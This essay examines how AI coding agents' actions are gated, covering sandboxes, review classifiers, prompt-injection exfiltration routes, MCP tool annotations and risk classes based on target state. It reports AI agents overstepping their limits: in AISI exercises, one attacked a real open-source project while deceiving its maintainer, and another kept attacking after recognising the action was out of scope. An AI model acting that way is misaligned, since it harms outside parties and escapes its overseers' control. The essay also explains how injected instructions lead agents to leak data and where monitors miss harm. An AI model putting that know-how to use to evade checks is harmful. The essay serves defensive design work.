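OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts from the sandbox instead. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox on a user's own computer turns off network access and limits writing to the workspace, which is the current folder and some temporary ones. A few folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's Git history, and `.codex`, which belongs to Codex.

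An agent that needs more than this has to request approval. By default the request goes to the user, but the user can choose to send it to a second agent, the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the events that lead to a review:

- A command needs wider permissions than the sandbox gives it.
- The sandbox or a policy has blocked a network request.
- The agent wants to edit a file outside the folders where it may write.
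- A call to an outside tool needs approval because of the tool's annotations or the user's settings.
- The agent's browser is about to open a new website or domain.

The review policy blocks agents from sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, or taking destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. The reviewer also assigns each action a risk level. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them. High-risk actions can go ahead only if the user has sufficiently authorised them and no rule forbids them. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions.

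These four kinds overlap heavily with Anthropic's groups. The larger difference is in which actions reach the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Most requests to leave the sandbox are for mundane things such as network calls and simple scripts, so leaving it is a poor sign of danger in itself. It works as a simple first filter, after which the reviewer considers trust, disclosure, safeguards and authorisation.

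The filter misses harm that stays inside the sandbox. Suppose the workspace contains the only copy of a spreadsheet, which the user never added to version control. Codex can delete it without review because the deletion doesn't leave the workspace. In Claude Code, a shell command to delete the spreadsheet would go to the classifier. OpenAI reduces this risk by recommending read-only mode for folders that aren't under version control, but a version-controlled folder can still contain files the user never added.

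Users can also move the boundary further than they realise. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. A Python script can do nearly anything the user can do, so this rule removes most of the boundary. Anthropic suspends such permissions when a user enters auto mode, but acknowledges that its list of them is incomplete.

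A company can add a trust boundary at the sandbox's network edge, as OpenAI (2026) describes doing in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Codex may contact expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own domains, without asking. It needs approval for unfamiliar domains and may not contact pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text.

### Boundary-crossing is independent of irreversibility

Both companies' rules mix permission with reversibility, although the two are separate. Ordinary actions fall into all four combinations:

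| | Within the agent's boundaries | Across a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can undo it, or there is nothing to undo** | Editing a project file under version control | Reading a credential that the agent came across; renaming a colleague's branch |
| **Nobody can undo it** | Permanently deleting the agent's own scratch file; sending an email that the user dictated | Permanently deleting a colleague's only draft; publishing a confidential script |

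Permission and reversibility depend on different facts. If the colleague has a backup of the draft, someone can undo the deletion, but the colleague still hasn't agreed to it. If the colleague agrees and there is no backup, the agent has permission to delete the draft permanently. A gate therefore has to check for backups separately from checking the user's instructions for permission.

Reading the credential is the least clear entry in the table. The file stays unchanged, but the agent's session record now contains the credential, so a careful owner would replace it.

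Disclosure cannot be undone, but it does not always cross a boundary. A company that tells its agent to publish a press release has authorised the disclosure, whereas nobody authorised the leak of the script.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems both require clearer permission when an action is harder to undo or more harmful. Anthropic's would block the deletion of the old branches partly because the request was vague and partly because the deletion was irreversible. The same vague request would have been enough if the agent had only listed the branches. OpenAI's policy requires more authorisation for a high-risk action than for a low-risk one.

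### What does "clean up my branches" permit?

A developer usually has some branches on her own computer and shares others through a server. If she tells an agent to "clean up my branches", she could mean any of these:

- Delete the branches on her computer whose work is already in the main version. This loses almost nothing.
- Delete every branch on her computer except the current one. This loses any work that she hasn't uploaded.
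- Delete the branches on the server that she created. A colleague may have continued work on one of them.
- Delete all the old branches on the server. Some of these were never hers, although she may think of the whole project as "my" project.

The sentence fits all four, and she may not have considered the difference. If she hasn't, a gate can't find the boundary by analyzing her words more closely, because she hasn't set one yet.

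Anthropic uses a conservative rule that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. So "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches that the agent selected. Likewise, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

Applied literally, the rule would stop all work, because a user who asks for a bug fix doesn't say which files to open or which lines to change, and the agent has to choose. The rule is workable in auto mode because file reads and edits inside the project never reach the classifier. For the remaining calls, the classifier mainly uses the rule to decide whether the user said something specific enough to permit an action that a block rule would otherwise stop.

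Even there it can be too strict. Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and has only one job running. She has identified the job, and the agent only needs to look up its number. If she has four jobs running, the agent has to guess. Auto mode's classifier can't distinguish these cases because it receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the results of those calls. It also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because results can contain hostile text that might mislead the classifier. The Codex reviewer receives relevant results and can run its own read-only checks, so it has a better chance of distinguishing the two cases but is more exposed to hostile text.

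Users also delegate choices deliberately. "Delete my largest scratch files until 10 GB is free" leaves the selection to the agent, and asking the user to approve each file would defeat the purpose. A better test is whether the user has specified a range of options and would accept any of them. The scratch-file request passes this test, but the request about the branches doesn't, because the user would not accept some of the deletions that her words could cover.

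The rule is too lenient when the user makes the mistake. If she tells the agent to drop the database "orders", wrongly believing that she is connected to a test server, the rule permits the deletion because the agent didn't choose anything itself.

In practice the classifier often applies the rule too loosely. In most of the wrongly allowed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project) hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which replaces the history of a shared branch. In other cases the classifier treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm. OpenAI defines one kind of consent more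 narrowly. A user who overrules the Codex reviewer approves only one retry of the exact action it refused, and the reviewer can refuse again.

Delegation between agents can also create false consent. An agent may hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent working under its direction. The subagent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at handover, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's original request.

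### When earlier steps move the boundary

Some actions cross a boundary only because of what the agent did beforehand. Suppose an agent that helps with customer support can post updates on a public status page. Whether a post is safe depends on what the agent has read in the same session:

| What the agent has read | What a public post could do |
|---|---|
| Only the company's public documentation | Repeat what is already public |
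| A customer's private file | Reveal private data by mistake |
| A customer's private file and a message from a stranger | Reveal private data because the stranger's message contained an instruction to do so |

The last row is an example of the combination described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. These attacks work because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a web page or an email. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can get text in front of it may be able to make it fetch private data and send it out.

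One tool can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, a program that connects agents to GitHub. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests, which could leak the private contents.

An accidental leak needs only two of the three conditions. In the GitHub Gist case, nobody had planted an instruction, but the agent had access to a script that might have been confidential and a way to publish it.

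The trifecta describes what an agent can do, so a developer can check for it before the agent starts and remove one of the three abilities. Willison recommends that users who combine tools themselves avoid giving an agent all three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways and needs only one to succeed. But many useful agents need all three. An assistant that answers email, for example, has to read strangers' messages, consult private records and send replies.

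A gate can be less restrictive if it records when the agent first reads private data and when it first reads untrusted content in a session, and raises the risk class of every external message after both have happened. A label on the tool, such as MCP's annotation for tools that deal with the outside world, can't do this because it stays the same from one call to the next. Once the agent has opened one customer file and read untrusted content, the gate will raise the risk class of all its later external messages, including those that have nothing to do with the customer. Starting a new session clears the record, but if the agent saved the customer's details in an ordinary-looking file, the next session can read them without the gate recording that it has read private data.

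The gate also has to recognise every way of sending data. Willison points out that an agent can send stolen data to an attacker by loading an image from a web address or giving the user a link to click, since the address can contain the data. Fetching a web page normally counts as a read, so a gate that allows all reads would miss this. Codex blocks this route for the commands it runs by denying them network access by default. Its web searches use a stored index by default instead of live pages, which reduces its exposure to planted instructions but doesn't make the results trustworthy.

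Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the contents of files, so it can register that the agent opened "notes.txt" but not that the file contained a password. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the contents, since sending a project's secret settings to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it. This argument is convincing when the tool call makes the secret obvious, but much less so when the agent copies a few private lines into an innocent-looking message. A separate check scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

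### How AISI counted unsanctioned actions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. Its August 2026 *Incident Report* describes agents attempting a security exercise on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and deceived people in the process. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

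AISI used "unsanctioned" to mean that an action went beyond the scope of the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from the sandbox. They had not broken an express ban either. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes AISI's technical report as acknowledging that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of the incident by the company Chaos Labs, says the instructions named networks inside and outside the permitted scope but did not address use of the public internet.

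In *Incident Report*, a commentary on the study, Willison (2026) calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had no network sandbox and had switched off the models' security filters. This is a fair criticism of the precautions, but it doesn't show that the actions were within bounds. The project belonged to strangers, so AISI could not have authorised an attack on it. A gap in the user's instructions can make it unclear what the user authorised, but it doesn't change who owns the target.

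The count depends heavily on which boundary is used. If only requests to leave the sandbox counted, as in Codex, most or all of the 19 actions would be excluded, because an agent with open internet access doesn't need to ask. Under Anthropic's rule about the agent's own choices, all 19 would count.

The number of crossings also depends on how one divides up an agent's behaviour. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. Counting runs instead of actions avoids some of this difficulty. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. But the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that agents in other runs had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some of the instructions, which made the permitted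 route to a solution appear forbidden. The figures show that such actions can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often agents cross boundaries in ordinary use.

A later AISI study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much a clearer boundary would help. The researchers put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated exercises with its security filters off. The usual instructions listed the networks that were in scope, which did not include the public internet. In ten scenarios that had produced the most unsanctioned behaviour in early testing, the model acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the number fell to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on the instructions not explicitly ruling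 out unlisted targets, although the reduction might be different in scenarios not chosen for their high rates of unsanctioned behaviour.

In the same ten scenarios, the model asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No human was there to answer, so the testing software always replied with the same message, telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this as permission. A gate that accepts any reply as consent would also wrongly allow the action.

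*ScopeBench* (2026), a set of 30 security tasks, shows how to specify a boundary precisely enough to count violations. For each task, the graders have a list of the system parts, identities and operations that are forbidden, with any exceptions. The list links every prohibition to a clause in the agent's instructions, so the graders can't penalise an agent for breaking a rule it never received. An agent can't complete any of the tasks without taking a forbidden action, so an agent that respects the boundary has to fail.

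A precise boundary helps little if the agent misjudges which side of it a target is on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the most serious AISI case in simulation. Mythos 5 often claimed, for poor reasons, that the project's maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file.

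The researchers then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these, the model usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the action was out of scope and would harm someone. But when they let it continue the task, it went ahead in every run they observed, even with all 16. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Because the model could recognize the boundary and still cross it, a separate gate has to enforce the boundary.

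## How can a tool declare its risk in advance?

A gate needs information about what each tool does, and the easiest source is the tool's author. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the program that runs the agent and connects it to servers. The client first requests a list of tools from each server. Each entry gives the tool's name and inputs, and may include annotations, which are labels the author attaches to describe the tool's behaviour. The client therefore has any annotations before the agent proposes a call.

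### The four annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four true-or-false annotations for behaviour. The meanings and defaults below come from *v2026_07_28*, the official Python library's data types for the current version. The description of client behaviour comes from a March 2026 post on the MCP blog.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
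| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds things | True | Show a warning before the call runs |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry safely after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open world of outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content and flag that the call crosses a trust boundary |

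The destructive and idempotent annotations only matter for tools that are not read-only.

None of the four annotations shows whether an action can be undone. A tool that sends email only adds a message, so its author can truthfully mark it as non-destructive, although nobody can unsend the message. A tool that moves files to a bin may count as destructive even though the user can restore them in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi note that the annotations do not specify an inverse action, who may perform it, what it costs or how long it stays available.

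The idempotent annotation is also narrower than it seems, because it covers only repeated calls with the same arguments. The agent that paid Bob twice had generated a new reference number the second time, so an accurate annotation on the bank's tool would not have prevented the duplicate payment.

The open-world annotation depends on where the server runs. "Outside" might mean beyond the user's computer or beyond the company's network, so two careful authors could label the same tool differently.

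### Why a missing annotation counts as the worst case

Annotations are optional, which makes it easier to publish a server. If an author supplies none, the client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and deals with the outside world. A missing annotation gives no information, and wrongly assuming that a tool is harmless could lead to the loss of a folder, while wrongly assuming the worst leads only to an unnecessary prompt. Treating unannotated tools as harmless would also give the most lenient treatment to tools whose authors had never considered the question.

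Clients don't all apply these defaults strictly, and a programmer can easily reverse one by accident. In the Python data types, a missing annotation has the value `None`, which Python treats as false in a condition. A client that shows a warning "if `destructive_hint`" will therefore show no warning for an unlabelled tool, although the intended default is to treat the tool as destructive. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the C# library, where a missing value is also empty, clients should assume the value is true.

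### Are annotations from an untrusted server worth anything?

A server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, part of the current specification, therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This requirement is more important because the defaults already describe the worst case. An annotation can only lower a tool's apparent risk or leave it unchanged, and a malicious author would want to lower it to get more lenient treatment.

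When developers first discussed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that they would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what clients could do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server.

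According to the Model Context Protocol blog, imperfect annotations are also useful as input to a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each tool call. One rule might block open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. The blog argues that the annotations don't need to be perfectly trustworthy if the engine checks them against other signals.

This works well for honest servers that make occasional mistakes, and for spotting contradictions, such as a tool named `delete_file` with a read-only label. It is much less convincing when the annotation would remove a safeguard, because a malicious author could label an open-world tool as closed to avoid the rule about private data. The engine would need independent evidence that the tool can't write, such as a sandbox that blocks writing, to skip a confirmation safely, and with that evidence it hardly needs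 the annotation. The blog recommends sandboxes or network controls wherever somebody needs a guarantee.

Most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install and make no finer distinction. As of March 2026, no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The blog's closest example of filtering in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. OpenAI's Codex does use annotations as one reason to send a call for review.

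### What changed in July 2026

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists large changes to how clients and servers communicate, but none to the meanings or defaults of the four annotations.

One of the changes does limit what annotations can express. A server may no longer vary its tool list between connections or in response to earlier requests on the same connection. So if an agent has just opened a confidential file, the server can't respond by relabeling a tool as more dangerous for that agent. The list may still depend on the caller's credentials, so a server can leave out the deletion tools for callers who lack permission to delete.

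Several developers want more annotations. Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a discussion group in April 2026. It counts six proposals, and the four on the group's initial agenda are all drafts. The proposals include labels for trust and data sensitivity. Jonathan Hefner, who helps maintain MCP, objected to an early draft of one proposal because he couldn't tell how the new annotations would change a client's behavior. Asking what an annotation would change is a useful test, because a label that doesn't affect any decision adds work for tool authors without making anyone safer.

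### How annotations compare with a registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi compared annotations with their own registry, which covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and uses the levels R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). To do this, they converted each set of annotations into a level:

- A read-only tool is R0.
- Any other open-world tool is R4.
- A closed-world tool that only adds things is R1.
- A closed-world tool that may destroy things is R3.

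No combination of annotations gives R2, because the annotations can't show that a further action would compensate for the effect. The researchers found comparable annotations for 481 of the tools.

| Registry level | Tools in the registry | Tools compared | Same level from annotations | Higher from annotations | Lower from annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 (62.1%) | 303 | 280 | 23 | 0 |
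| R1 | 31 (5.8%) | 28 | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| R2 | 18 (3.4%) | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| R3 | 39 (7.3%) | 39 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| R4 | 115 (21.5%) | 98 | 73 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 536 | 481 | 363 | 85 | 33 |

The two sources gave different levels for 118 of the 481 tools, or about a quarter. Most of the agreement was on read-only tools. Of the 292 tools with a read-only annotation, 280 were also R0 in the registry. The levels matched for only 83 (44%) of the other 189 tools, which are the ones a gate most needs to distinguish.

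In 81 of the 85 cases with higher ratings, the conversion produced R4 because the tool was open-world and not read-only. Contact with an outside service doesn't make an action irreversible, so this rule is bound to overrate some tools. The researchers chose the rule themselves, and a milder one would have produced fewer high ratings and probably more low ones.

The low ratings are fewer but more worrying. Ten tools were annotated as read-only but rated R4 in the registry. If the registry is right, a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run irreversible actions without asking anyone. If a gate prompts a human for everything rated R2 or higher, using annotations instead of the registry would remove the prompt for 20 tools and add one for 41.

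The registry is a draft that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance, so a disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. In his AI-assisted review, Sufi left two of the 150 sampled tools unrated because he lacked evidence of how they worked. His ratings matched the registry for 75 of the other 148, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. They matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry rates R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. The sample deliberately included every available R1 and R2 tool, so the overall match rate would probably be higher across the whole registry. Even so, the registry is a better guide to the ends of the scale, where a tool does nothing or something drastic, than to the levels between.

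### Rules on arguments

One label per tool is too coarse when the arguments change what the tool does. During Sufi's review, an AI suggested rating a browser's search tool R0 because searching a page changes nothing, but it had missed an optional argument that saves the results to a file.

The registry handles this with ordered rules. Each tool has a base level for its broadest effect, and rules can lower that level for narrower kinds of call. Suppose a file-editing tool has an argument that requests a preview of the edit:

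1. The classifier starts from the base level, which assumes a real edit.
2. It checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches. One rule lowers the level to R0 if the preview argument is exactly true.
3. If the agent omits the argument or supplies the wrong type of value, no rule matches and the base level stands.

A rule of this kind should describe a specific form of call that is known to be safe, because a rule that only matches dangerous words will miss any danger its author didn't think of.

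Database queries show why. A rule might lower the level of any query that begins with SELECT, but such a query can also call functions. If the shop's developers have written a function that closes a customer's account, this query closes account 1042:

`SELECT close_account(1042);`

The query contains no DELETE or UPDATE, because those commands are inside the function, which is stored in the database. PostgreSQL also accepts a form of SELECT that creates a new table from the results. A safer rule would accept only queries that read named columns from named tables and call no functions. Even then, one of those "tables" could be a view, a stored query that may call functions. Connecting through a database account without write permission is a stronger safeguard than any rule about the query's text.

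The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 of Waghmare and Sufi's rule checks. They derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows its rules, and don't test whether those rules are right. They also ran three simple queries against a real PostgreSQL database, and none changed the data, but three are too few to conclude much about the queries an agent might write.

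### Two schemes for comparison

Younesi assigns a tier to each call rather than to the tool. His tiers run from R0 to R3 and don't correspond to Waghmare and Sufi's levels, despite the similar names.

| Tier | What it covers | Example calls |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reading only | Searching a calendar |
| R1 | Reversible changes with little impact | Drafting an email without sending it; adding a private event |
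| R2 | Changes that outsiders can see, or that affect money or privacy | Emailing an outsider; moving a meeting and notifying the attendees |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Permanently deleting a file; deleting emails in bulk |

Younesi's tiers combine reversibility with "blast radius", meaning how much a call affects. A narrow search may be R0, while a bulk export through the same tool is R2 or R3. Younesi rates emailing an outsider only R2, but Waghmare and Sufi put such disclosures at their highest level. Younesi's ranking is more useful for deciding how much confidence to require from a small model, while theirs is better for judging whether anyone can take the email back.

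It isn't clear how much these tiers improved Younesi's gate. Ignoring risk information led to only one more wrong call at R2 or above when the same share of calls went to the larger model. The tasks included no R3 calls, so the test provides no evidence about the most destructive actions. Younesi describes the tiers as research annotations, not a safety guarantee.

The twelve classes in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, are broader:

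| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Querying transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Scoring or simulating | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Writing a memo | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Setting priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Adding a case note | Reversible |
| A6 Submit internally | Closing a case | Semi-reversible |
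| A7 Communicate externally | Notifying a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Blocking a card, or trading within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Releasing a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Reporting suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Altering permissions | Irreversible and amplifies risk |
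| A12 Delegate | Creating another agent | Amplifies risk |

For each deployed agent, the institution lists the classes it permits and those it prohibits. Unlike an MCP annotation, this list can be tested against the agent's actual permissions. A policy that describes an agent as read-only is wrong if the agent's credentials allow writing. The classes also help describe what agents can do as a group. One agent might retrieve account data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, so the group can move funds though no single agent can do the whole job. The draft requires the group's profile to record that combined ability.

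These classes are still broad. A8 includes a trade that the bank can cancel, but the same trade becomes final when the cancellation window closes, even though the agent and its permissions haven't changed.

### A server that enforces its own tiers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built tiers into an MCP server for Valkey, an open-source data store that applications often use to keep data in memory. According to AWS's *Guardrails and tracking usage*, the server separates three kinds of operation:

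- **Read** operations are always available.
- **Write** operations can modify data, but the server still blocks destructive commands in this tier. An example is `FLUSHALL`, which deletes everything in the store.
- **Admin** operations have a high impact and are off by default. Using them requires both a setting on the server and explicit confirmation of every call.

These tiers are stronger than an annotation because the server refuses a forbidden command even if the client ignores the labels. But they don't limit the total damage. An agent with write access could overwrite records one by one and destroy much of the data that `FLUSHALL` would have deleted. The write tier also blocks `FLUSHALL` on a scratch store, where it would do no harm, but lets an agent overwrite a vital record in a live store.

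AWS offers a separate option that makes the whole server read-only, and suggests using it to explore production data. This lets the target affect which actions are allowed, but only if the person who starts the server knows that the store is live and remembers to use the option.

### What no label can tell in advance

A tool's annotation doesn't cover the risk of combining it with the agent's other tools. The Model Context Protocol blog describes an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer. Accurate labels on both tools would not have revealed the danger of using them together. A client can find out which tools a session contains before the agent starts. The state of the target, which an annotation also leaves out, is harder to account for because it can change until the moment of the call.

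The same tool, with the same label, can be easier or harder to undo depending on the state of the file it acts on. Git's reset tool is an example. Git keeps a "staged" copy of each file that will go into the next commit, separate from the copy in the user's folder. The reset tool removes files from the staged set, and the usual way to reverse this is to add them again. When Waghmare and Sufi tried this with a file whose two copies were identical, adding it again restored everything. When the user had staged one version and then kept editing, adding the file again staged the newer version instead of the earlier one.

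Likewise, a tool that drops databases has the same label for all four "orders" databases, even when that label is correct. An operator can partly address this by running a separate server for each database and restricting the one that connects to the live system. The financial draft similarly profiles each deployment separately, because an agent with test credentials poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials.

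But a restriction chosen at set-up reflects only what the operator knew then, not whether last night's backup succeeded, whether a colleague has added records since, or whether the team has started serving customers from what used to be a test system. The Model Context Protocol discussion group has not decided whether annotations should be able to change between calls, and its agenda includes a draft proposal for checking a specific call before it runs.

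## How does the state of the target raise the risk class?

To distinguish the shop's four "orders" databases, a gate has to look up facts about the target each time the agent proposes a call. Suppose the gate uses four risk classes. A class 1 call runs, a class 2 call runs in a changed form (for example, after the gate saves a copy), a class 3 call waits for a human, and a class 4 call does not run.

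The gate can assign the class in five steps:

1. Identify the exact target. The gate replaces a name, a pattern or a default connection with the unique identifier of each thing the call would affect.
2. Look up the target's state in a source other than the agent's own account, such as the cloud provider's records.
3. Apply the rules, each of which turns a fact about the target into a class. One rule might give class 3 to anything live.
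4. Where a fact is missing or the lookup fails, use the highest class that the rule could have given.
5. Take the highest class from any rule.

As a formula:

class(a, t) = max( base(a), c₁(t), c₂(t), …, cₙ(t) )

Here a is the call and t is the target. The base class, base(a), is the call's class on the most harmless target it could act on. Each c(t) is the class implied by one fact about the target. This notation isn't standard, but Waghmare and Sufi also let a call's worst effect determine its level. If a call has several targets, such as forty files that match a pattern, its class is the highest that any of them gives. Finding that class requires listing the targets first. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a client that makes such a list, showing the user which files an agent is about to delete.

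The state of the target can raise an action's risk class only if the base class is below the top level. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, the SQLite tool for writing queries already starts at the top level, because their method starts high and lets evidence lower the level. The formula gives much the same result, because every fact is unknown before the lookup and unknown facts count as the worst case.

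Taking the maximum also prevents reassuring facts from cancelling out an alarming one. If one rule gives class 4 and four others give class 1, the average is 1.6, and a gate that used the average would probably let the call run.

### Why raising needs only a suspicion

Under this rule, the class stays low only if every fact about the target is good. The rule is this strict because an unnecessary check wastes much less time than losing a live database. Suppose a human check takes two minutes, and recovering from the loss would take 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. If the human always catches the mistake, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance that the target is live exceeds 2 in 6,000, or 1 in 3,000, and a name containing "staging" isn't strong enough evidence to rule out a chance that small.

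The same evidence may be strong enough to raise a class but not to lower it. "Prod" in a database's name is a reason to raise the class, since few people give a scratch copy such a name. "Test" in the name is weak evidence for lowering it, because databases often keep their names after their purpose changes. An agent's statement that it is connected to a live system should also raise the class, but neither its statement that the system is a test copy nor a tag it can edit should lower it.

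Waghmare and Sufi set strict conditions for lowering a call's level because the earlier state can be restored. The organisation must specify what the system will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. Before the call runs, the system must confirm that it has saved the state. If it can't, the call returns to its original level. A saved copy of a private file can't justify a lower level for a payment or for changes to other files. Raising a level requires only a recorded reason.

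Their software treats recipients similarly. Once an agent has read data in a session, the software assigns the highest risk level to any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. It does this even without evidence that an unlisted destination is dangerous.

Raising the class on suspicion alone produces more prompts, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them. The calculation above is based on a human who always catches the mistake. If they catch only one mistake in ten, the check is worthwhile only when the chance of a live target exceeds 1 in 300. Adding rules also adds needless prompts. Suppose a gate looks up six facts, and each lookup wrongly raises the class of 5% of harmless calls. If these errors are independent, the gate raises the class of about 26% of harmless calls (1 − 0.95⁶). A rule that seldom catches anything may therefore make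 the gate less safe overall, even though it can never lower a class.

### Which facts matter, and where can a gate find them?

Six facts cover most of what separates a harmless deletion from a disaster:

| Fact | Where a gate can read it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Live or test | The account, the type of credential, an environment tag, or the cluster (a group of servers that a team manages together) | Whether a "test" system has since gained real users |
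| Shared or private | The owner field, the access list, other people's recent changes | Whether someone who hasn't changed it lately still depends on it |
| Backed up | The list of backups, the time of the last successful one, the record of the last practice restore | Whether the backup includes everything that matters |
| Protected against deletion | A setting on the target | Whether an unprotected target is unimportant or somebody forgot the setting |
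| Public | The access settings | Who has already seen or copied it |
| In use now | Open connections, attached machines, recent traffic | Whether someone will need it next month |

The type of credential is one of the better signs of whether a target is live, because the service itself enforces the distinction. The payment company Stripe issues separate secret keys for testing and for real payments, which begin with `sk_test_` and `sk_live_`, so a gate that can read the key can determine whether a refund will move real money. A test key can't move real money even if the agent believes it can. But the key covers only Stripe. If somebody has connected the shop's test system to its real mailing service, a test refund could still email a real customer.

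An environment tag is weaker evidence because it is only a label someone attached, and the system behaves the same way if the label is wrong.

Protection settings both block actions and provide evidence about the target. GitHub lets a project's administrators protect a branch, which by default blocks deletion and force-pushes. RDS, Amazon's managed database service, has a deletion-protection setting that makes requests to delete the database fail until someone turns the setting off in a separate call.

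A deletion should get a higher risk class when its target is protected, even though the first attempt will fail, because an agent that receives the error may turn the protection off and try again. Turning it off destroys nothing and is easy to reverse, so a gate that evaluates that call alone might allow it. The gate should give the call at least the class of the deletion it makes possible. The protection setting also shows that somebody thought the database worth protecting, though the absence of protection shows very little about whether the database matters.

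Some facts need to be considered together. A scratch copy usually has no backup and doesn't need one, so if a missing backup always implied class 3, the gate would interrupt routine cleanup it should allow. A better rule would ignore the missing backup when the gate has positive evidence that the target is a copy. Another rule might give class 4 to a live target without a backup, although either fact alone would give only class 3. The gate still takes the highest class, but some rules now depend on two facts. Writing a rule for every combination is impractical, because six facts that can each be good, bad or unknown have 729 combinations.

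### Deleting one volume

A volume is a virtual disk that a firm rents from a cloud provider. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to free some space in the staging system, and the agent proposes this call:

`delete_volume(name="orders-data")`

The agent's credential gives it access to two projects, and each has a volume with this name, so the gate can't identify the target. It returns the call to the agent with a request for a unique identifier, and the agent chooses `vol-31`. The gate then uses that identifier for its lookups and in the call it passes to the provider. If it passed on the name instead, someone could give that name to another volume after the check.

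The gate then looks up the facts:

| Item | What the gate finds | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Base class for deleting a volume | Deletion has no direct undo, so the gate saves a copy first | 2 |
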